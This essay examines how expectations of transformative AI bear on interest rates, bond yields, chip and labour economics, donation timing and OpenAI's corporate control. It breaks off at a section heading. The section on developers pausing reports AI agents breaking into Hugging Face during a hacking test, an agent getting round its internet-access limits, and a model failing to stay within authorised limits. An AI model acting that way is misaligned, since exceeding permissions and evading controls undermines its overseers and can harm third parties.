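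Power plants have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to chips. They last much longer, and because chips need electricity, a power shortage would make existing plants very profitable. But plants can't be moved, and their owners need electricity to stay expensive for decades. Robots that could build solar panels in large numbers would end the shortage. High interest rates would also lower the price of a plant more than the price of a chip, because more of the plant's earnings lie far in the future.

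Some people have suggested that computing power could become money, since AI could turn it into almost any good or service. *Compute As Money* compares it with the usual requirements for money, which are that people accept it as payment, state prices in it and can store value in it. Chips meet these requirements poorly because they differ from one another, break down and are hard to move or divide. Credits for computing time meet them better, but providers usually don't accept each other's credits. The essay concludes that computing power is closer to a commodity or a capital good, because it is useful even to someone with nobody to trade with, whereas money works because other people accept it. Kenyans without bank accounts traded mobile phone minutes in the 2000s, which is a precedent for using computing credits as a currency where banks are weak.

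### Testing what lenders expect

People who lend money for thirty years have a strong reason to think about what the world will be like when they get it back. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed using this to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. The initials stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The test relies on a standard approximation:

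Real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly extinction risk + curvature × growth

Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With a curvature of 1, someone who is twice as rich gets half as much out of it. With impatience at 1 percent and curvature at 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What people expect | Growth per year | Extinction risk per year | Real interest rate |
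|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Suppose a woman is sure she will be 30 percent richer next year. An extra dollar will mean less to her then, so she won't give one up today for less than about $1.31 next year. She would much rather borrow and spend some of her future wealth now. If everyone expects the same, they all want to borrow and nobody wants to lend, so the interest rate rises until borrowing and lending balance.

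Expecting extinction also raises interest rates. If people think there is a 5 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year, they see the same chance that money saved today will be useless, so they save less and borrowers have to offer more to get a loan. High rates alone therefore don't show whether markets expect abundance or extinction, but low rates should count as evidence that they expect neither.

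The same reasoning applies to the fear that property rights will lapse. A lender who sees a 5 percent chance each year that her claim will become void will want about 5 percentage points more in interest, even if she is sure she will survive. Low long-term rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect a widespread loss of property rights.

Chow and his co-authors observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong about it. In the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they also argued that real rates can help forecast when the technology will arrive. The economists Andrews and Farboodi report that a 2026 version found higher medium-term real rates in countries where people expect faster growth and in countries where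 growth turns out faster. Earlier studies had mostly found a weak or negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

American long-term real rates were still in the low single digits at the end of 2025. Rates that low are good evidence that investors are not confident of a growth boom, but they are compatible with a fair number of investors taking the possibility seriously. If investors were certain of 2 percent growth for twenty years and then 30 percent growth for ten, the formula would put the interest rate on a thirty-year loan at nearly 12 percent. If they gave the boom a one-in-five chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be only about 3.7 percent, and with even odds it would be about 5.1 percent. The rate stays low because a bond is worth most to its owner in the futures without a boom, so those futures largely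 determine what she will pay for it.

Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take away their income may save more.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises another objection: "economic growth" covers several different things. The formula assumes that people get less out of each extra dollar as they have more to spend. But if growth consists partly of new kinds of goods, a dollar could be worth as much to someone in thirty years, when she is richer, as it is now, because she will have better things to spend it on. She then has less reason to borrow against her future income. Some models that include a growing variety of goods allow real rates to stay flat or fall as growth speeds up.

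### Why share prices could fall while dividends rise

High interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for income they receive later, and this applies to shares as well as bonds. For a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate, the simplest formula is:

Share price = yearly dividend ÷ (interest rate − dividend growth)

If impatience is 1 percent and curvature is 2, the value people place on extra money falls faster as they get richer than it does in the table above. If people expect 2 percent growth, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a share paying $1 a year costs about $33. If they suddenly expect 30 percent growth instead, the interest rate jumps to 61 percent and the share price drops to about $3. After ten years of that growth, the share's dividend is nearly $14 and its price is about $44, slightly more than if growth had stayed slow.

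The result depends on the curvature. With a curvature of 1, faster growth and higher interest rates cancel out and the share price doesn't change, and below 1 the price rises. Extinction risk always lowers the price, because it raises the interest rate without adding to dividends. With a curvature of 1, a risk of 5 percent a year cuts the price of the same share from $100 to about $17.

Trammell and Patel accept that share prices may fall, but they compare assets by the income they produce. This comparison is reasonable for an owner who can wait. But someone who has to sell in the first few years, perhaps because she has lost her job to AI, would get very little for an asset that later makes its buyer rich.

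### Saving to win a share of AI labour

The test above treats everyone as gaining from growth in the same way. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds competition between savers. In his model, AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives, and wages start going to whoever controls the AI that took over the work. The total amount of labour stays fixed, and each household's share of it depends on how rich the household is that day:

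Household's share of AI labour is proportional to (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share, so nobody gains by having saved. If it is 1, a household with twice the wealth of another gets twice the AI labour, and if it is 2, four times as much. Maresca doesn't specify how wealth would determine these shares, but suggests it could be through markets or politics.

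He assumes that productivity grows 30 percent a year once the AI arrives. He uses forecasts of the arrival date from Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The interest rates below apply in the first year after people start to expect transformative AI, long before most of them think it will arrive.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra dates | Thirty-year rate, Cotra dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus dates |
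|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from letting wealth matter at all. Beyond a λ of 1, making it matter more has little effect.

Households in the model save around 80 percent of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. This saving drives down the return on machines, yet interest rates stay high, because capital gives its owner a claim on future AI labour and bonds don't. Anyone who lends money gives up a chance at a larger share of that labour, and wants a higher interest rate in return. But since all the households start out equal and save equally, they end up with the same shares as before, having consumed less than they would have liked.

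The high interest rates depend on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a person's share of AI labour. If AI labour went to the rich in proportion to all their wealth, including bonds, lenders would need no compensation for holding bonds instead of other assets, and the extra saving would probably push interest rates down. So the model gives a convincing reason for people to save more, but a less convincing one for interest rates to rise.

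### What happened to bonds when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured how yields on American government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. They chose these dates because changes in investors' beliefs should be easiest to see then. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and keeps it until it is repaid. If a new model makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction, the formula implies that long-term yields should rise.

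Bond yields fell around the release of AI models. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields were still lower about six weeks after a release. The fall usually began in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

To test whether this result could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, the random dates matched the real result about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a window of 30 days on either side, they matched it about 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

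The pattern is clearer when encouraging releases are separated from disappointing ones. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer near 17 of the release dates and further away near the other 13. Yields fell significantly only near the 17 dates when the forecast moved closer. Randomly chosen dates showed a fall that large less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Another test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, gave weaker results, especially over the longer window.

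An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from 2025, also found falling yields but covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases therefore provided a partial check on that finding, and yields fell around the encouraging ones too. Removing any one release changes the result little, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the test predicts. In a simple version of the theory, with a curvature of 2, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30. Alternatively, each would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large. They also show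 that a lower chance of extreme events can't fully explain the reaction, because it would have raised the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally. Ordinary long-term bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

### Who buys the bonds?

Several economists have tried to explain how AI could raise growth and lower interest rates at once. Interest rates rose sharply in Maresca's first model but fall in a later one, whose abstract Marginal Revolution published as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the later model, annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Shares earn over 20 percentage points a year more than safe loans, compared with 6 today.

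The explanation is that people hold different assets. AI enriches people who own shares and other risky investments. People who mainly hold safe bonds get little of that gain and may lose their wages, so they expect to be poorer and save as much as they can. The formula still works if its growth term is the growth of these savers' incomes, not of the whole economy. In this scenario, an owner would earn high returns on shares and almost nothing on bonds.

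In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, AI makes rich people richer, they save a large part of the gain, and the extra savings push interest rates down. This doesn't require anyone to get poorer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean investors have lowered their growth expectations. They think good news about AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If that were the main reason, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have changed around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

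Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release open models, which anyone can download. One possible reading is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's later explanation. But the comparison covers only a few releases, and the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

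These explanations differ on whether investors expect faster growth, and the bond data can't show which is right. But the explanations weaken the case for treating low interest rates as a forecast that transformative AI is far off. They also make long-term bonds look less risky than the original formula suggests, since rates might never rise enough to destroy the bonds' value.

### AI shares as insurance

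People who fear losing their income to AI might buy shares in AI companies as insurance, even at a high price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, explains in the preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper from his outline and that one proposition, on whether people would block AI development, is wrong as written. That error doesn't affect the part about share prices.

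In the model, a singularity, meaning a sudden leap in what AI can do, has a small chance of happening each year. If one happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. At the level of risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by only a fifth. AI stocks therefore pay their highest dividends when households most need the money.

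With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, investors in the model pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of dividends from other companies. The gap narrows if the singularity might also kill everyone, because shares would then pay nothing. Households would prefer to insure themselves fully against a singularity, but they can't buy the stakes that founders and early investors hold, or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

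The gap in the model resembles the actual gap between AI companies and others, but high prices could also mean that investors simply expect large profits. Andrews and Farboodi's data contain some evidence against the insurance explanation. If good news about AI made people want more insurance, shares in Nvidia, which supplies chips to several of the main AI companies, should have jumped around the encouraging releases. Apart from a brief period early in the window, the shares moved much as they did around random dates.

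If Chen is right, AI shares would return less on average than their prospects suggest, because buyers have already paid extra for the protection. They would still suit someone who lives on wages and has no other stake in AI, but a founder whose fortune already depends on AI would be paying extra to take on more of the same risk.

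## Can money steer events while AI capability is rising fast?

Suppose an investor chose her assets well and is a hundred times richer halfway through takeoff. She may want to spend the money immediately, perhaps to help one developer overtake another, fund AI safety research, or help elect a different government. Her success would depend on what other people will sell her and whether money can speed up work that takes time.

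### Chips, people, AI labour and politics

Most of the money is spent on computing power. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), found that the four companies' total planned capital spending, much of it for AI data centres, was 77 percent higher than the year before. At that rate, they would together spend a billion dollars about every twelve hours. One rich person can do little to change the total but could make a large difference to a small developer or a safety laboratory.

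The supply of chips limits even the largest buyers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Factories can't raise output much faster at short notice, so a buyer who offers more mostly takes chips from someone else. If every buyer's budget rose tenfold overnight, chips would cost far more and nobody would have more of them. Over several years, high prices lead to new factories and power plants, but developers also need electricity and sites for data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by The Economist's count.

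Human researchers are scarce too. Leading developers have expanded their staff two- to threefold a year, but someone who already knows how to train a frontier model probably works for a rival. AI labour can partly make up for this shortage, and developers are buying a lot of it for their own use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, a working year would cost about $150,000, as much as many salaries.

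Political spending is small by comparison. The grantmaker Manifund, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), expects spending on the 2026 American elections to reach $20 billion, about what the four technology companies would spend in ten days. But voters and officials don't have to do what a donor wants, and a very large donation may help the donor's opponents raise more money.

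### Are chips and researchers substitutes?

A developer with plenty of AI labour may still need chips to test its ideas. If so, owning chips gives a person influence over how fast the technology improves. If clever researchers can manage with few experiments, her chips matter less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with this production function:

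Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. F combines computing power and labour into "research effort", using the kind of formula economists use for machines and workers in the whole economy. The dispute is over σ, the elasticity of substitution in F.

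If an AI system could do everything a human researcher does, labour, L, would include as many copies of it as the developer could run. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more copies, which would find better algorithms. If chips and labour are substitutes, this feedback loop explodes without any new chips when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, it explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible because it would have let human researchers set off an explosion without AI.

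They estimated σ from what four developers did between 2014 and 2024. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek together gave them 27 yearly observations. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the test is how strongly the companies responded:

ln(computing power per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee.

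Whitfill and Wu then measured K by the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those keep growing. A company with ten times as many chips, whose best model also takes ten times as much computing to train, can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

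The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The error matters only if the ratio changed from year to year, and nobody knows whether it did.

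The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices another way. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but values above 1 imply substitutes and 0.89 implies complements.

The difference matters a great deal to an owner of chips. In the table below, chips and labour start out equally important, AI multiplies research labour by 100, and the number of chips for experiments stays the same. The last column shows what a developer would then gain by doubling those chips.

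| Elasticity | Research effort after labour grows 100-fold | Further gain from twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 98% |
| 0 | No change | 100% |

If the elasticity is 2.58, the developer with the best AI researchers would be far ahead, and having twice as many chips for experiments would barely help a rival catch up. If it is near zero, anyone who owned a lot of chips could decide which developer moved ahead and charge heavily for it.

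Chips keep some value even in the first case, because AI researchers run on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this use of chips but not their use in experiments. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more research and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks hold back everything else. An owner of chips would therefore also want access to a very capable model, which its developer might not grant.

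Research speed also tends to rise less than proportionally with spending. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), speed rises with the square root of research computing (an elasticity of one half), so doubling the speed takes four times the computing, and going ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much.

### Can progress feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a related question: could AI progress keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or computing power? They find that it could if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

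Return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1 percent more research effort. They put it at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. On that index the last quantity is about 6.5, so the middle one has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

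Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per index point. As of early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. The index has since risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research.

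The gain per point seems to be rising, though. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which two researchers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If one began, the leading developer could get far ahead of rivals that have more cash.

The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that each take half the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing, training would be only twice as efficient, and paying for more work on that step would achieve nothing.

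Some improvements in algorithms also seem to pay off only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until someone buys more chips. Chip owners would do well if capability worked this way. But researchers may have found improvements of this kind only because their employers kept building larger models, and they might find other kinds if chips ran short.

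Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this financial feedback loop can operate within one company long before AI changes the whole economy. Industry revenues have grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund most of developers' spending. For now, this lets investors help decide which companies can keep competing, apart from any legal powers they have as shareholders. A developer that could buy chips with its own revenue would need investors less.

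### What larger budgets have bought

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An expert chose them as important and difficult. An AI system gets $300 and 72 hours for each problem and must write a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, for a total cost of about $20,000. Four other models solved none.

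Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, with some changes to the setup. Astra solved five problems in all, at a cost of more than $220,000. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions had cost about $10,000 each, and the next three cost about $67,000 each. Yet no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

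By late October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that customers couldn't use the model behind them. OpenAI may have spent heavily on these proofs too, so they don't show that the better model was cheap. But an outsider with a large budget and the older model would probably have solved far fewer problems.

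Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* similarly notes that one result's price of about $2,000 leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of developing Astra. A customer doesn't have to pay all of these costs herself, but she depends on others having paid the rest.

Results in AI research have been less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or $10,000 for about 4 percent, but stressed that this was uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, contributed little. But they started from a version that people had already improved many times, so the easier gains were probably gone.

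*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has cleared the low branches, running it longer yields few more apples. A more capable model can reach higher branches, but the buyer has to wait until a developer makes one and agrees to sell it.

This limit may be loosening. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, James Tillman explains that early reasoning models improved with longer thinking only up to the maximum length used in their training. A model trained to think for at most 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) did no better when given a million. Some newer models keep improving well past their training length, so a rich buyer could spend thousands of times the usual amount on one valuable problem, such as finding a cheaper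 way to train AI. Tillman expects this to work best where a system can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking. It would be less useful to a donor who wanted a good arms control treaty.

A larger budget already gives one researcher an advantage over another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that two equally able people with unequal budgets will produce unequal work, and that employers will attribute the difference to talent. However, a fixed budget has bought better results every year, so a poor laboratory may soon be able to do what a rich one can do now. Even a short lead could still be important during takeoff.

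### When developers stop or refuse to sell

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

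OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent got round limits on its internet access, this time pausing other training and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

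Neither company paused for lack of money or chips. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so more spending could shorten the pause only by producing those safeguards sooner. Money spent on safety research could therefore affect the pace of AI development more than the same amount spent on chips. The companies chose to pause, and some of the pauses lasted only weeks. Investors who were losing money could press for an earlier restart, and a rival could use the time to catch up.

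Delay could also free up computing power for safety research. In the example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety, and the rest for customers. Its computing power quadruples each year. If it delays the capability research by a year, it can do the same research at the same speed with an eighth of its computing power, which leaves much more for safety.

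A developer may also keep running a model but refuse to sell its strongest abilities. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities. That limit was a safety measure, but a developer could do the same for commercial reasons, because chips that are serving customers aren't available for its own research. If that research became valuable enough, customers would have to pay far more or go without.

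### Should donors give now or buy AI labour later?

People who want to fund AI safety have to decide whether to spend their money now or save it until AI can do the work. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* argues that spending now makes it more likely that enough research is finished if advanced AI comes soon, while investing pays for more research in total if it comes late.

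In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for waiting to donate. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times by investing it. She could then hire thousands of AI researchers without having to recruit and train people. Large institutions would be slow to adapt, so she might find remarkable bargains for a while. MacAskill and Davidson would use this labour for neglected work, such as defending against biological weapons, improving computer security and understanding how AI systems work internally.

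According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30 to 50 percent would be better. Its main reason is that other donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as hers. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. Manifund calculates that if she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, donors may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and her share will be 1 percent.

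The calculation is persuasive if the value of a gift depends on its share of the total. That would be roughly true if donors were all bidding for the same few researchers. It is less true if AI labour becomes cheap and has plenty of useful work to do, because one donor's spending then does little to reduce what another's can achieve. MacAskill and Davidson list crowding out by new money as one consideration against their view.

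A donor who waits also needs someone to sell her the AI labour. The restrictions of 2026 suggest that developers might hold back their most capable systems just when she planned to use them. The models she could buy might still be good enough for much safety research, but her tools would be worse than those of the developers whose systems she wanted to make safe.

Another objection is that some things take years however much money is available. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations need time to build a record and earn the trust of officials, journalists and AI companies. MacAskill raises a similar worry about his own argument, that giving money away well may depend on real-world lessons that are learned one after another and that extra thinking can't speed up. Manifund adds that donors learn what works from early grants.

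MacAskill and Davidson also discuss the risk that a donor's values change while she waits. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a written constitution. But committing money early can rule out better uses later. One donor in the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* had put money into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for gifts to charities, and a year later thought the best opportunities were of a kind the fund could not support.

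A reader of Manifund's post quoted Zvi's objection that money saved for later will come too late, because by then either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Another reader defended MacAskill by saying that he sees very large differences between the futures in which people survive. If he is right, money that influences which of those futures comes about could be worth more than money that prevents extinction.

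*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disputes the view that most of today's research will hardly matter once AI does most of the work. Suppose people produce 10 units of safety research and AI later produces 1,000. If the two simply add up, doubling the early work increases the total by only about 1 percent. If AI instead multiplies whatever people have understood by then, doubling the early work doubles the total. The multiplicative model seems more likely to hold for basic ideas about what to test than for routine experiments, which AI could repeat quickly.

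A donor can also buy AI labour now. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an employee of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes that funders reward projects that can usefully spend more than $100 million on automated research. The author wants total spending on AI safety to reach between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two or three years. The Erdős results are a reason for caution, since a project could spend that much on repeated failures. But such projects would show which kinds of safety work AI can already do.

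Donors who expect money to stop being useful at an unknown date can spread their gifts over time. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that the money he has set aside to donate will stop mattering after the singularity, and he wants to give an equal amount each year until then.

A textbook result about saving gives a rough benchmark for how fast a donor should give. Suppose the chance that money stops being useful is the same every year, and each doubling of a year's gifts does the same amount of additional good. Each year, the donor should then give away a share of her remaining fund equal to that chance, whatever return she expects on the rest. If the chance is 10 percent, she should give a tenth each year, which comes to 27 percent of the fund's present value over three years, close to the bottom of Manifund's range. She would give MacAskill's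 5 percent only if she put the yearly chance below 2 percent or believed, as he does, that a dollar will do much more good later.

Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia are giving sooner. They had donated half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to donate 81 percent, as he explains in *Donating 80% while it still counts*. Their net worth still rose 18 percent after inflation over the past year. Lately they have favoured political donations. MacAskill and Davidson might not object to their giving sooner, because they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

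## Do the owners of AI companies control them?

Some well-off people in Silicon Valley fear they have only a few years to get rich before AI permanently fixes everyone's economic position. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of them in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). He thinks futures in which only a few owners do well are a tiny share of the possible outcomes. Even in such a future, he writes, the worst case for everyone else might be owning a moon, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate.

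Someone with this fear would naturally want shares in an AI developer. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, a claim on the profits gives investors little or no say in who runs the company.

### What OpenAI promised its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 that could take outside money. OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment, and expected lower caps for later ones. Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

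Investors also gave up control. They agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter, which sets out its mission, came first even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and directors with a financial stake couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI was willing to merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then received less or nothing.

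By 2023 the warnings were blunter. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), part of OpenAI's corporate structure, opens with a notice that the company may never make a profit, has no obligation to make one, and could spend all its cash flow on research. In a similar notice about another of its companies, OpenAI Global, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation, because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

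NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported OpenAI's notice to investors as a warning that money might become obsolete, which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. Such a notice protects a company from investors who might later sue for profits, so it is better evidence that OpenAI wanted to be free to pay them nothing than that it expected money to lose its value.

### The end of the profit cap

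On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that becomes valuable if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

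Removing the cap helps investors most if AI makes the company enormously profitable. The investor in the example would now keep all $5 billion. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful developers.

The nonprofit's claim to the excess profits was a kind of property, and it lasted six years. OpenAI's board unanimously approved exchanging it for a 26 percent stake and a warrant after taking independent financial advice, so the claim was not seized. Whether the price was fair depends on how likely the company was to exceed the caps. The nonprofit gained from the exchange if profits never exceed the caps, but it probably gave up most of the proceeds if they exceed them a hundredfold.

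The new shares carry little power over decisions. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft can't choose any of them with its 27 percent stake. Microsoft's contract may give it more power than its shares do. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies. Other shareholders have no such right, so they couldn't use their shares to obtain OpenAI's best models if the company stopped selling them.

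OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, and spent nearly a year in talks with them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the deal closed, records that the nonprofit would keep control.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had objected that directors of the new company would no longer have a legal duty to put the mission ahead of investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider everyone its decisions affect, a weaker duty than putting the mission first. At the start, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people weighed the mission against profits on both boards.

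### The board that dismissed Altman

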